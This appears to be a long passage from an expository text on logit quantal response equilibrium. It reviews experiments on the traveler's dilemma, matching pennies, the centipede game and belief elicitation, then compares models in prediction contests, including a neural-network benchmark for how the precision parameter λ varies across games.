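Logit QRE explains this by a cascade. Capra and colleagues' estimate of the noise corresponds to a λ of about 0.12 for each cent. Suppose claims are in whole cents, the penalty is 5, and a player is certain that the other will claim 80. Claiming 80 then earns 80, and any higher claim earns 75. At this λ, the 5-cent loss makes each higher claim 0.55 times as likely as 80. There are 120 higher claims, so the player claims 80 only 1.5% of the time and otherwise picks almost evenly among the higher claims.

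Against this nearly random opponent, raising a claim from x to x + 1 gains a player a cent if the opponent claims more than x, and loses R cents if the opponent claims exactly x or x + 1. The opponent's claims are spread over 121 amounts, so either of those two is unlikely, and raising the claim increases average earnings until it reaches about 190. A claim of 190 earns about 135 cents on average, compared with 85 for a claim of 80. At the same λ, this difference makes 190 over 400 times as likely as 80. Once both players claim high amounts, undercutting by a cent gains very little, and noise keeps them from doing it reliably. The average claim in the logit equilibrium is about 183.

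With a penalty of 80, claims do not cascade upward, because a claim above 80 loses 80 cents against an opponent who claims 80. The player therefore claims exactly 80 about 99% of the time, and the opponent has no reason to go higher. For penalties of 10, 20 and 25, the model with the same λ predicts average claims of about 174, 149 and 133. Compared with the experimental averages, its predictions are too low for small penalties and 30 cents too high for a penalty of 20.

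The first step of the cascade depends on how many claims the modeller lists, as in the red bus and blue bus example. If players could claim only multiples of 10 cents, the probability of claiming 80 in that step would be 13% instead of 1.5%.

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play a similar game only once, with claims between 180 and 300. About 80% made the lowest claim when the penalty was 180, and about 80% made the highest when it was 5. These players had no chance to learn what others do, so an equilibrium with correct beliefs is a less natural explanation for their choices than for those in the ten-round experiment.

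The "random player" column suggests that a simpler account fits about as well as the logit equilibrium, with players taking one step of reasoning and responding to a random opponent. *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* varied the two players' penalties independently and found some support for this. Changing a player's own penalty accounted for the entire effect on claims of changing both penalties. In a QRE, the other player's penalty should also affect a player's claims, because it changes what the other player claims. It did have a significant effect when the player's own penalty was low, with claims falling as the other's penalty rose, so some players did think about the other's incentives.

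Players might also claim high amounts because they want both players to earn more. That would explain claims near 200 when the penalty is small, but generosity alone would not explain why claims fall sharply as the penalty rises.

### Matching pennies with one payoff changed

Goeree and Holt also ran a one-shot test of the own-payoff effect, players' tendency to favour an action when its payoff rises. Twenty-five people played each role. Column earns 80 cents if the players mismatch and 40 if they match. Row earns 40 for a mismatch, 80 for a match on (Down, Right), and an amount that varies between games for a match on (Up, Left). Changing that amount affects only Column's choice probabilities in the Nash equilibrium.

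| Row's payoff at (Up, Left) | Up, Nash | Up, observed | Left, Nash | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Nash equilibrium predicts choices well in the symmetric game. In the other two games, it predicts Column's choices fairly well but does not predict Row's response at all.

Logit QRE gets the direction right in all of these cases, but Row players respond more strongly than it allows. At any λ, the logit equilibrium has Row playing Up at most about 85% of the time in the second game and Down at most about 65% in the third, where 92% of people chose Down. The model limits Row's response because Row anticipates Column's reaction. When the payoff is 44, Column mostly plays Left, which leaves Row little to gain from Down. A Row player who thought Column would choose at random would expect 60 cents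 from Down and 42 from Up, and a moderate λ of 0.14 would then produce the observed 92%.

In experiments with many rounds, the logit model errs in the opposite direction. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found that it overpredicts the own-payoff effect in the Ochs experiment, where people played the same game more than 50 times. Experienced players seemed to treat the row player's large prize as smaller than it was.

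### A game that separates noise from risk aversion

Risk aversion is an obvious reason to undervalue a large prize. To test this explanation, Goeree and colleagues designed a game in which each player chooses between a safe action that pays 200 or 160 cents and a risky one that pays 370 or 10.

| | Column plays Left (safe) | Column plays Right (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up (safe) | Row 200, Column 160 | Row 160, Column 10 |
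| Row plays Down (risky) | Row 370, Column 200 | Row 10, Column 370 |

In the Nash equilibrium for players who care only about their average earnings, Column plays Right 53% of the time. Noise alone cannot push this below 50%. If Column played Right less than half the time, Down would be Row's better action, so Row would play Up less than half the time. Right would then be Column's better action, so Column would play it more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. This argument relies only on the rule that players choose better actions more often, so it applies to every regular QRE.

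In the experiment, 68 participants across six sessions each played ten rounds with random partners. Column played Right only 35% of the time, and Left was the more common choice in every session. Noisy players who cared only about their average earnings would not choose Left more often.

Goeree and colleagues then added the standard curved utility function to the logit model and estimated risk aversion, r, together with the noise for their own game and two earlier sets of matching-pennies data. They estimated r at 0.44 in the new game, 0.42 in the Ochs data and 0.43 in the payoff-magnitude experiment of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber. Participants in the new game also chose between safe and risky lotteries with the same payoffs, and these choices gave an r of 0.31. This lower estimate uses no data from the game but still predicts average play in it well.

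Without noise, risk aversion can't explain the own-payoff effect. In ordinary matching pennies, Column can win only one of two amounts, so Row has to play Up half the time to make Column indifferent, regardless of Row's own payoffs or either player's risk aversion.

The three estimates agree impressively well, but the Ochs figure is hard to explain as risk aversion. Ochs paid people in lottery tickets, which gave them a chance at a fixed prize. Doubling the tickets doubles the chance of winning, so even a very risk-averse person should value tickets in proportion to their number. Goeree and colleagues conclude that this payment method failed to remove risk aversion, but r may instead measure a more general tendency to undervalue large numbers. Goeree and colleagues also tried a model in which people distort probabilities, which fitted about as well, but only if people treat small probabilities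 as even smaller, the opposite of what psychologists usually find.

The noise estimates, however, differed by a factor of 15 across the three data sets, even with utilities put on a common scale. Goeree and colleagues suggest that differences in payoff scales, participants and procedures may explain this variation.

### Multiplying the payoffs by four

*The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, directly tested whether λ stays constant when stakes change. The experiment had eight sessions with 12 participants each. In each session, participants played two of four matching-pennies games, for 50 rounds each.

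In game A, Row wins 90 cents at (Up, Left) or 10 cents at (Down, Right), and Column wins 10 cents at the other two outcomes. Game B is game A with Column's payoffs multiplied by 4, and game C is game A with both players' payoffs multiplied by 4. Game D is game A with Row's 90-cent prize cut to 40 cents. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up with probability 0.5 in all four games, and Column plays Left with probability 0.1 in A, B and C and 0.2 in D.

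In a logit QRE, multiplying a player's payoffs has the same effect as multiplying that player's λ by the same factor, so changing the size of the payoffs should change how people play. None of the four payoff-magnitude effects that the model predicted was statistically significant.

The next table gives the λ estimated for each game, with payoffs in units of ten cents. The observed frequencies are averages of the session figures that Goeree and colleagues report. The last two columns give the logit model's predictions from their pooled estimates of risk aversion and noise, which are the same for all four games.

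| Game | λ | Up, observed | Left, observed | Up, with risk aversion | Left, with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.38 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| C | 1.97 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| D | 7.33 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

If λ were constant, the estimate for C would equal the estimate for A, 5.38. If people instead made the same choices in both games, λ × payoff would be constant, and the estimate for C would be a quarter of 5.38, or 1.35. The actual estimate for C is 1.97, much closer to 1.35. Quadrupling the stakes raised λ × payoff by less than 50%, whereas a constant λ would have quadrupled it.

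Games B and C differ only in Row's payoffs, and comparing them shows the failure directly in players' choices. At the λ that fits game B, quadrupling Row's payoffs should raise the probability of Up from 0.71 to 0.80 and lower that of Left from 0.22 to 0.15. Players instead chose Up slightly less often in C than in B, and Left about as often.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber also fitted a simpler model in which players follow the Nash equilibrium but sometimes "tremble" and pick an action at random. It fitted better than logit QRE in three of the four games (A, C and D). This is surprising, because the tremble model always predicts that Row plays Up half the time, and Row played Up more than half the time in every game.

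The logit model has difficulty because one λ has to fit both players. In game A, a λ low enough to match Column's 23% rate of playing Left implies that Row plays Up 88% of the time. A λ high enough to match Row's actual rate of 64% implies that Column plays Left only 11% of the time. The tremble model is moderately wrong about Row but can match Column exactly, which is enough to give it the higher likelihood. Its better fit is therefore poor evidence that people follow the Nash equilibrium apart from random slips.

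Letting λ vary between people significantly improved the fit of the logit model, and this variation could also explain the weak effect of stakes.

Goeree and colleagues argue that risk aversion can explain the results without such differences. With r = 0.43, quadrupling an amount of money multiplies its utility by 4 to the power 0.57, or about 2.2, so the players' stakes rise by much less than the payoffs do. Row's larger prize also becomes less attractive relative to the smaller one, which removes the conflict between fitting Row and fitting Column. In the table, the predicted change from B to C is then close to zero, as in the data. This model uses two parameters for all four games, and it still gives the printed frequencies a higher likelihood than the tremble model does with a separate tremble rate for each game.

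This is the best single account of these four games, but it makes λ harder to use as a measure of rationality. The estimates in the table range from 0.75 to 7.33 for participants from one university, and most of that range could come from leaving the curvature of utility out of the model.

### Passing in the centipede game

Each player moves only once in matching pennies, but in the centipede game players take turns, and a small chance of error late in the game can change what is sensible at the start. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, used two piles of money. In the four-move version, the first player, A, can either take 40 cents and leave B with 10 cents, or pass. Each pass doubles both piles and lets the other player take the larger one or pass. If both players always pass, A gets $6.40 and B gets $1.60.

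At the last move, B earns $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so B should take. Expecting this, A should take one move earlier, and so on back to the start. In every Nash equilibrium, A takes the 40 cents on the first move.

Only 37 of the 662 games in the whole experiment ended at the first move. In the four-move version, players who reached a given move took the larger pile 7% of the time at the first move, 38% at the second, 65% at the third and 75% at the fourth.

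Agent QRE accounts for passing because its players are noisy, and each player's mistakes give the player before them a better reason to pass. The calculation works backwards from the last move. With λ = 2 per dollar, B takes 96% of the time at the last move, since passing loses $1.60. The 4% chance that B passes, which would earn A $6.40, raises the value of passing at the third move from 80 cents to $1.02. This is still below the $1.60 from taking, so A takes 76% of the time. At the second move, B can take 80 cents or pass for an expected $1.05, and takes 38% of the time. At the first move, passing is worth an expected 99 cents to A, compared with 40 cents for taking, so A takes 24% of the time.

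The model therefore explains why most people pass at first and why taking becomes more common later. It does not fit the first move well, because for every λ it predicts at least about a 23% chance of taking on that move, more than three times the observed rate. EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, notes that errors may also include players trying out different strategies, which would make noise more common in early rounds.

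In 1992, McKelvey and Palfrey themselves attributed the passing to altruism. Suppose a few people always pass because they want the total to grow. A selfish player might then pass in the hope of facing such a person, or to be mistaken for one. At the third move, A gains on average from passing if B has more than a 1 in 7 chance of passing at the last move. It makes no difference to A whether B would pass out of kindness or by mistake, so it is hard to tell from the early moves which explanation is right.

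The last move is more informative, because a selfish player who makes no errors always takes there. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated that about 5% of people were altruists. At that rate, altruists would make up only about 8% of the B players who passed at the second move and reached the last, yet 25% of players passed there. Either some of those passes were errors or altruism was more common than estimated. McKelvey and Palfrey included both altruists and errors in their model.

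Another way to separate the explanations is to keep the total payoff constant, so that passing no longer benefits the pair. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey did this in *An Experimental Study of Constant-Sum Centipede Games* (1996) and found that people still often passed, which noise can explain but altruism does not.

A level-k model explains early passing without altruism or much noise. It assumes that the least thoughtful players choose at random. A player who responds to them passes at every move except B's last one. An A player who expects B to do this takes at the third move, and a B player who expects A to take there takes at the second. A takes at the first move only after four such steps of reasoning. If few people reason that far, taking at once will be as rare as in the data. But the model still needs some noise to explain passing at the last move, because a player at any level above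 the lowest would take there.

Evidence is mixed on whether people can learn to take earlier in the centipede game. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the original design with ten rounds and new partners each time, and found that play moved toward immediate taking somewhat faster than in the original experiment. Goeree and colleagues note that taking in the first stage remains uncommon even with repeated random matching.

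### What people expect the other player to do

The experiments so far don't show whether players respond noisily to correct beliefs, as QRE assumes, or respond well to beliefs that are noisy or wrong. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) measured players' beliefs directly, several times for the same game, which let them separate noise in choices from noise in beliefs.

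Their games are versions of matching pennies in which Row wins X at (Up, Left) or 20 at (Down, Right), and Column wins 20 at the other two outcomes. X took six values from 1 to 80. In the main treatment, 110 students at Columbia University and Barnard College first played each game twice. They then saw each game five more times, mixed in with others. Each time, they stated the probability that a randomly chosen earlier participant had picked a given action, and chose an action themselves. They got no feedback until the end, so repeating a game gave them no new information.

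The gap between a participant's highest and lowest stated belief on the same question averaged 25 percentage points for Row players and 21 for Column players. When a participant's stated belief changed, their choice tended to change with it, so the variation was not just careless reporting.

People also chose noisily given their beliefs. Column players took the better action 85% of the time and Row players 64%. When a Column player's stated probability of Up rose by one percentage point, the chance of playing Left changed by 0.4 to 1 percentage points. This held even for beliefs far from 50%, where small changes in belief would not affect a perfect optimiser's choice. These results support the part of QRE in which people are more likely to choose better actions and the size of the advantage matters.

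Friedman and Ward fitted a model to each participant, then removed each kind of noise in turn. With noise only in actions, the model's predictions of a participant's choice frequencies were off by an average of 11 percentage points for Row and 13 for Column. With noise only in beliefs, they were off by 11 and 16. Predictions of random choice were off by 36 and 41. The two kinds of noise were therefore about equally useful for explaining the data. In a logit model with fixed, correct beliefs, both have to be counted as imprecise choice.

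A QRE fitted to one game can predict choices badly in other settings. Friedman and Ward give a hypothetical example in which each player takes the better action in a matching-pennies game 60% of the time, because they are unsure what the other will do. Now suppose each action instead pays a fixed amount equal to its average payoff in that game. The fitted QRE still predicts 60%. But people no longer have to guess what the other player will do, so they might choose the better action 95% of the time.

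Beliefs were also wrong on average, but only for one role.

| X | Up, actual | Up, Column's median belief | Left, actual | Left, Row's median belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 80% | 27% | 20% |
| 40 | 42% | 69% | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 51% | 33% | 66% | 65% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% | 74% | 70% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 74% | 70% |
| 1 | 31% | 10% | 74% | 74% |

Column players greatly overestimated how often Row would chase the large prize. When X was 80, the median Column player expected Row to play Up 80% of the time, but Row played it half the time. Row players' beliefs about Column were noisier but close to correct.

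Friedman and Ward propose that everyone first notices Row's unusual payoff. Column stops there and expects Row to follow it. Row goes one step further and thinks about how Column will react. Row players did take longer to state their beliefs. In separate games that were identical for both groups, they were also more likely to expect an opponent to think ahead. The roles were assigned at random, so playing as Row must have caused this difference.

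Asking participants to state their beliefs changed some of their behaviour. When X was 80, the share of Up among participants who later stated beliefs fell significantly in the second stage, to 38%. Column's behaviour was much less affected, and a control group that never stated beliefs showed no such shift. This makes the comparison of Row's beliefs with earlier play less certain. Column's bias is harder to dismiss because it is large and appears in all six games.

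The table also shows Column players choosing the worse action more often than the better one. At X = 40, Row played Up only 42% of the time, which made Left better for Column, yet Column chose Left only 25% of the time. Regular QRE does not allow this. Wrong beliefs could explain it, because Right is better for someone who expects Up 69% of the time. In the second stage at X = 80, Row players also favored the action with the lower average payoff. They chose Up only 38% of the time, although it was worth 21.6 points on average and Down was worth 14.6. A curved utility function could explain that, as in the risk-aversion model, and Friedman and Ward estimated strong curvature for Row players. But they too paid players in chances to win a fixed prize, so they warn against interpreting the curvature as risk aversion.

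### Direction and stakes

McKelvey and Palfrey also tested the effect of stakes in the centipede experiment by running the four-move game with every payoff multiplied by 4. With λ held at 2, agent QRE predicts that this raises the chance of taking from 24% to 76% at the first move and from 38% to 96% at the second. The observed rates rose from 7% to 15% at the first move and from 38% to 44% at the second. Goeree and colleagues report that in a later experiment with potential payoffs in the thousands of dollars, people took earlier, but most still did not take at the first move.

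Higher stakes push behaviour towards the Nash equilibrium in this game, but far less than a constant λ implies. The response in matching pennies was also smaller than implied, with no significant effect from quadrupling payoffs. When experimenters changed one payoff relative to the others, behaviour usually moved in the direction QRE predicts, often by a large amount. Claims fell as the penalty rose, and Row tended to choose the action with the larger prize in Goeree and Holt's games. The clearest exception is the safe-and-risky game, where QRE predicts the right direction only if the model includes risk aversion.

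Three factors could weaken the effect of stakes without reversing these other predictions. If utility is concave, a fourfold increase in money raises utility less than fourfold. Higher payoffs do not reduce noise in beliefs, because they give a player no information about what the opponent will do. Differences in precision between people make the fitted λ fall as stakes rise. The experiments support all three to some degree but do not show how much each contributes. A λ estimated at one level of stakes can therefore be used with some confidence to predict which way behaviour will move when relative payoffs change, but it is likely to exaggerate the effect of multiplying all payoffs by the same factor.

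## Prediction contests across many games

When researchers fit λ to the same game they use to judge the model, a close match is easy to get, but it doesn't show that the model can predict what people will do in the next game. Suppose one of two actions pays 5 more than the other. If people choose it 70% of the time, a λ of 0.17 reproduces that figure, and if they choose it 95% of the time, a λ of 0.59 does.

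A prediction contest removes this freedom. Researchers fit every model to one set of games, then score its predictions for a different set. A model with many parameters may fit chance patterns in the first set that won't recur in the second. Camerer, Ho and Chong add that even a good fit from models customised to each game doesn't rule out a better general theory. The only way to find out whether one exists is to apply general theories to many games.

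### Twelve games and a mistaken λ

A milder version of this test uses the same λ for every game. *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) compared five theories on twelve variants of matching pennies. At the University of Bonn, 864 students in 108 separate groups each played one of the games 200 times, with changing opponents and feedback after every round.

Two of the theories were Nash equilibrium and logit QRE. The other three describe players who react to experience:

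- In action-sampling equilibrium, a player recalls seven past moves by opponents and chooses the best response to them.
- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, a player recalls six past payoffs from each action and takes the action with the higher total.
- In impulse balance equilibrium, a player who would have earned more from the other action feels a pull toward it. The pulls in the two directions cancel out on average, and payoffs below the amount the player could have guaranteed count double as losses.

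Selten and Chmura pointed out that no theory connected λ to the structure of a game, so a λ fitted separately to each game would predict nothing. They therefore fitted one value to all twelve games. They measured each theory's error by the squared distance between predicted and observed choice frequencies. Impulse balance had the smallest error, followed by payoff-sampling, action-sampling, QRE and Nash equilibrium.

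*Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games* (Brunner, Camerer and Goeree, 2011) reanalysed the data behind this ranking and corrected several errors. After the corrections, Nash equilibrium still fitted worst, but the other four theories performed about equally well.

One of the errors, the estimate of λ, is visible in the original figures. Selten and Chmura reported a best-fitting λ of 8.84 per point, which makes players so precise that QRE nearly coincides with Nash equilibrium. In the first game, Column players chose Left 69% of the time. Nash equilibrium predicts 91%, and QRE predicts 88% at λ = 8.84 but 63% at λ = 1. Using λ = 1 instead of 8.84 brings QRE closer to the published frequencies in eleven of the twelve games. It also cuts the average squared distance from about 0.021 to 0.005, compared with about 0.004 for impulse balance, the leading theory, so most of the gap between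 the two theories came from the bad estimate of λ.

Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, accepted the corrections but not the conclusion that the theories were tied. In their new tests, both sampling theories did significantly better than QRE over all the games, and QRE significantly outperformed only Nash equilibrium.

The two teams also disagreed about why impulse balance does well. Brunner and colleagues found that the other non-Nash theories outperformed it in data from earlier experiments once they, too, gave losses extra weight. Selten and colleagues replied that this doesn't hold for the Bonn games, where the same change made both sampling theories worse and had no significant effect on QRE overall.

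A more serious problem for QRE is that its parameter, λ, didn't carry over between sets of games either. Brunner and colleagues' four estimates of λ, from three sets of games, ranged from 0 to 3.62. Different payoff units could account for some of that range, but an estimate of 0 would be 0 in any units. The sampling theories had the same problem. For action-sampling, the best sample size varied from 1 to 12. Selten and colleagues concluded that future research should try to predict such parameters from the structure of the game or from people's cognitive abilities.

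### Limited reasoning with logit noise

The students in Bonn had 200 rounds to learn how others played. People who are new to a game have not had that chance, so QRE's assumption that their beliefs are correct is harder to justify. A level-k model with logit responses, also called quantal level-k, keeps the noise but drops the assumption of correct beliefs. Level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players follow the logit rule as if everyone else were at level 0, level-2 players as if everyone else were at level 1, and so on.

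The lopsided matching-pennies game from the Ochs experiment shows the difference. The table uses λ = 1.5 per cent and assumes that players at every level have the same λ and know it.

| Level | P(Up) | P(Left) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.652 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.652 | 0.376 |
| 3 | 0.591 | 0.376 |
| 4 | 0.591 | 0.425 |
| QRE | 0.608 | 0.411 |

Level 1 is the earlier case in which each player expects the other to choose at random. A level-2 Column player expects Row to favour Up and therefore leans toward Right. Players at each level respond to the probabilities in the table row above theirs, whereas players in QRE respond to each other's actual probabilities. In a population with players at several levels, the overall choice probabilities would be a weighted average of the table's rows, and no player would have correct beliefs about that average.

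At λ = 1.5 the levels approach the QRE, but above about λ = 2.5 in this game they do not, because each new level applies the two equilibrium equations again and repeating them no longer leads to the QRE. QRE is therefore not simply the level-k model with unlimited reasoning. The level-k model also gives a single prediction in games with several equilibria, because each level has only one response to the level below.

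### Which models predict first-time play

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, combined ten published data sets, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. They divided the games into ten parts, fitted each model on nine and scored it on the tenth, using each part once as the test set. They repeated this ten times with new divisions. An earlier version of their work had divided individual choices instead of games, which is an easier test because a model can learn from some people's choices in a game before predicting other people's choices in the same game.

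Each model's score was the likelihood it assigned to the choices in the test set. Counting correct guesses would have scored a model that gave the most popular action a probability of 51% the same as one that gave it 99%.

Wright and Leyton-Brown had to modify Nash equilibrium before they could compare it with the other models. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to some action that at least one person took, and a single such choice reduces the likelihood to zero. They therefore added a tremble, which is a probability that a player chooses at random. The best-fitting tremble probability was well over one half, so most choices in the fitted model were random rather than equilibrium play.

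QRE predicted some data sets better than models with limited reasoning but no logit noise, and others worse. Wright and Leyton-Brown took this as a sign that logit noise and limited reasoning describe separate features of behaviour. Quantal level-k, which includes both, predicted the combined data best among the models they took from the literature, and on most of the individual data sets no other model beat it significantly.

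They then tested variations on it. The last column of the table shows, as a power of ten, how many times more probable the choices were under each model than under random choice.

| Model | Parameters | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy, no logit noise | 1 | about 90 |
| Logit noise, at most one step of reasoning | 2 | 87.4 |
| Quantal level-k, at most two steps | 5 | 108.7 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 110.5 |
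| Highest-scoring variant, at most three steps | 7 | 113.5 |

In a cognitive hierarchy, each player expects opponents to be a mixture of all lower levels, in the right proportions, and one parameter sets the average number of reasoning steps. Adding a single λ to that model multiplies the score by about 10²⁰, as does adding a second step of reasoning to a model that already has logit noise. These numbers are so large because small gains on each choice multiply. A model that raised the probability of every choice by 20% would reach a score of 10¹⁰⁸ after fewer than 1,400 choices.

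The parameters of quantal level-k also suggested why the simpler model does well. In the typical estimates, 32% of people were at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. With payoffs measured in cents, level-1 players had a λ of 0.16 and level-2 players had a λ of 0.56, but level-2 players acted as if level-1 players had a λ of only 0.05. Thinking two steps ahead may be tiring enough that people misjudge others.

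Another possibility is that level-2 players know some people choose at random, although the model can't represent that belief directly. Suppose one action is worth 20 cents more to the opponent. A level-1 opponent picks it 96% of the time. Mixing in level-0 players in the estimated proportions lowers this to 76%, close to the 73% that a λ of 0.05 implies. The cognitive hierarchy model includes this mixture in players' beliefs, so it needs no separate parameter.

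The large share of level-0 players is harder to interpret. Many researchers assume that nobody plays at level 0 and that such players exist only in other players' minds. A share of 32% could mean that many people don't think about their opponents, or that the model counts behaviour it fails to capture as random play. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* favours the first reading but points out that nonstrategic players need not be thoughtless. A better description of what they do would also change the predictions for everyone who responds to them.

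### A neural network as the benchmark

These contests rank models, but the winner may still be far from the best possible prediction. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, ran an experiment large enough to estimate this gap. They generated 1,208 games with two actions per player and counted each game once from each player's side, for a total of 2,416. They recruited 4,900 people online. The 4,673 who finished each played 20 different games against changing opponents without feedback, which produced 93,460 decisions in all.

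Payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 points, each worth one cent, and one randomly selected game determined the bonus. Zhu and colleagues included only games with an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. That excludes matching pennies, so their results don't apply directly to the games that most QRE experiments have used.

For the benchmark, they trained a neural network to predict how often people would choose each action from the eight payoffs alone, with no theory of how people decide. They then defined a model's completeness as

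(model's improvement over random choice) / (network's improvement over random choice)

A model's completeness is 0% if it predicts no better than random choice and 100% if it matches the network. The preprint by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) reports mean squared errors of 0.0875 for predicting 50% in every game, 0.0073 for the network, and 0.0218 for a model with one step of reasoning, logit noise and risk aversion. That model's completeness on this measure is therefore (0.0875 − 0.0218)/(0.0875 − 0.0073), or 82%. Zhu and colleagues average this with the result of the same calculation for R², the share of variation that a model explains, which is also 82% here.

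Even a perfect model would have an error of roughly 0.004, because the observed frequencies are based on about 39 choices per game and vary by chance. The network therefore achieves about 96% of the possible improvement, which makes it a demanding benchmark.

The next table compares models that use the same λ for all games to versions in which λ depends on the game. All except Nash equilibrium include logit noise and risk aversion.

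| Model | Completeness, same λ for all games | Completeness, λ depends on the game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | – |
| One step of reasoning | 82% | 91% |
| QRE | 78% | 86% |
| Two steps, separate λ for the opponent | 86% | 96% |
| QRE, separate λ for the opponent | 86% | 95% |
| Mixture of zero to three steps, separate λ for the opponent | – | 97% |

The completeness score for Nash equilibrium overstates how well it predicts choices. Nash equilibrium mostly predicts that everyone will choose the same action, and its squared error in the preprint is 0.1625, nearly twice that of random choice. Zhu and colleagues had to base the score on R² alone.

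A "separate λ for the opponent" lets players believe that others are more or less precise than themselves. QRE with this feature is no longer a true QRE, because players' beliefs can be wrong. Once the models allow for such beliefs, it makes almost no difference whether they assume that players stop after two steps or reason all the way to an equilibrium. Games with two actions and a stable outcome may be too easy to distinguish these two assumptions. Wright and Leyton-Brown's games, most of which had three actions per player, were a better test of how far people reason.

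### How the network sets λ

Zhu and colleagues used a second kind of network to let λ depend on the game. It takes the eight payoffs as input, passes them through three layers of 300 units each, and outputs a λ instead of a choice probability. The logit rule then turns this λ and the expected payoffs into a predicted frequency. The training data include no correct λ for any game, so training adjusts the network to output whatever values bring the logit rule's predictions closest to what people did. The researchers then score the predictions on games they kept out of training.

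This gives the model a lot of freedom, because with two actions, some positive λ can match any frequency above one half for the better action. But the model has to predict λ for a new game from the payoffs, before seeing the data. The jump from 86% to 96% therefore shows that the strength of people's response to payoffs varies between games in a predictable way. This variation may not be a difference in precision, though, since the network can also use λ to compensate for any other error in the model that makes choices look more or less decisive.

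Letting only the player's own λ vary produces most of the gain, with completeness of 94% in the two-step model. Letting only the λ that the player attributes to the opponent vary lowers completeness to 74%, below the 86% of the version with fixed values, so extra flexibility alone evidently does not improve predictions on new games. On average, players' own λ was 9.28 and the λ they attributed to opponents was 1.09. This agrees with Wright and Leyton-Brown's finding that people act as if others were much noisier than they are.

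### What makes a game complex

To find out what the network was responding to, Zhu and colleagues regressed λ on a list of each game's features, using a method that drops features with little predictive value. They combined the remaining features into a complexity index, where a higher score means a lower predicted λ.

An equilibrium that gives both players their highest possible payoff raised λ more than any other feature of a game. In such a game, each player can aim for the best outcome and expect the other to do the same. λ was lower when reaching an equilibrium took more steps of reasoning.

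The value of λ was also lower when players faced larger trade-offs between their own actions. Suppose action A pays 10 or 9, depending on the opponent's move, and action B pays 9 or 8. A is better by 1 either way. Now suppose A pays 10 or 0 and B pays 0 or 8. Against a random opponent, A is still better by 1 on average, but the player has to weigh a gain of 10 against a loss of 8. A fixed λ predicts the same mistakes in both games for someone with one step of reasoning and no risk aversion. But the first choice is much easier. People likewise rarely take a lottery that is worse in every respect.

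Three other features lowered λ: a higher maximum payoff for the player, more variable payoffs, and a maximum that exceeded the opponent's. Scaling up the player's payoffs increases all three, as well as the measure of trade-offs. The index may therefore partly measure the weak response to stakes that experimenters found in matching pennies, where λ also fell as payoffs rose. To match that weak response, the network has to lower λ when payoffs are larger, even if the game is no harder to understand.

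The listed features together explain only a third of the variation in λ. The rest depends on the payoffs in ways the network has learned but Zhu and colleagues have not been able to name.

A preregistered follow-up tested the index on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants, who stated after each choice how sure they were that it was their best decision. As in the first experiment, people responded less strongly to the same payoff difference in games with a high index. They also took longer over those games (correlation 0.23) and felt less certain (correlation 0.24). This supports the idea that the index reflects difficulty and not just the size of the payoffs, but it explains only about 5% of the variation in response time and 6% of the variation in certainty.

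The models trained on the first experiment also predicted the new games well. The two-step model had a squared error of 0.0160 with fixed λs and 0.0102 when the network set them. This is good evidence that the network didn't just memorise the original games. However, the new games came from the same generator and the new participants from the same online platform, so the follow-up doesn't show that the network could set λ for an auction or a game with ten actions.

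### What is left of λ as a trait

If λ changes with the game, it can't be a fixed property of the person, though it could still have a personal component. Suppose Ann is always twice as precise as Bob, and everyone is four times as precise in an easy game as in a hard one. Ann's λ might then be 0.4 in the easy game and 0.1 in the hard one, and Bob's 0.2 and 0.05. Someone who measured Ann in the hard game and Bob in the easy one would wrongly conclude that Bob was more rational. Comparing people by their λ is valid only if they play the same games.

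Zhu and colleagues did not test whether people differ in this orderly way, because they modelled the average choices in each game and deliberately left out differences between participants. To test for a stable personal component, a researcher could estimate how precise each person is relative to others in half of the games, then check whether that ranking holds in the other half. With only 20 choices per person, the estimates would be very rough.

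In Rogers and colleagues' 17 games, letting λ vary between games improved the fit more than letting it vary between people. This suggests that a published λ describes a group of people facing a particular set of games. Such a λ is often enough to predict average behaviour in similar games, and models with fixed λs reached 86% completeness without any information about which games were hard. But it is a poor measure of how rational someone is unless we also know how hard the games were.

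## Behaviour outside the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs and can check whether someone chose the worse action. Outside the laboratory, the researcher usually has to guess what each option was worth to the person choosing. The "noise" in a fitted model then includes mistakes, motives the researcher left out, and information only the person had.

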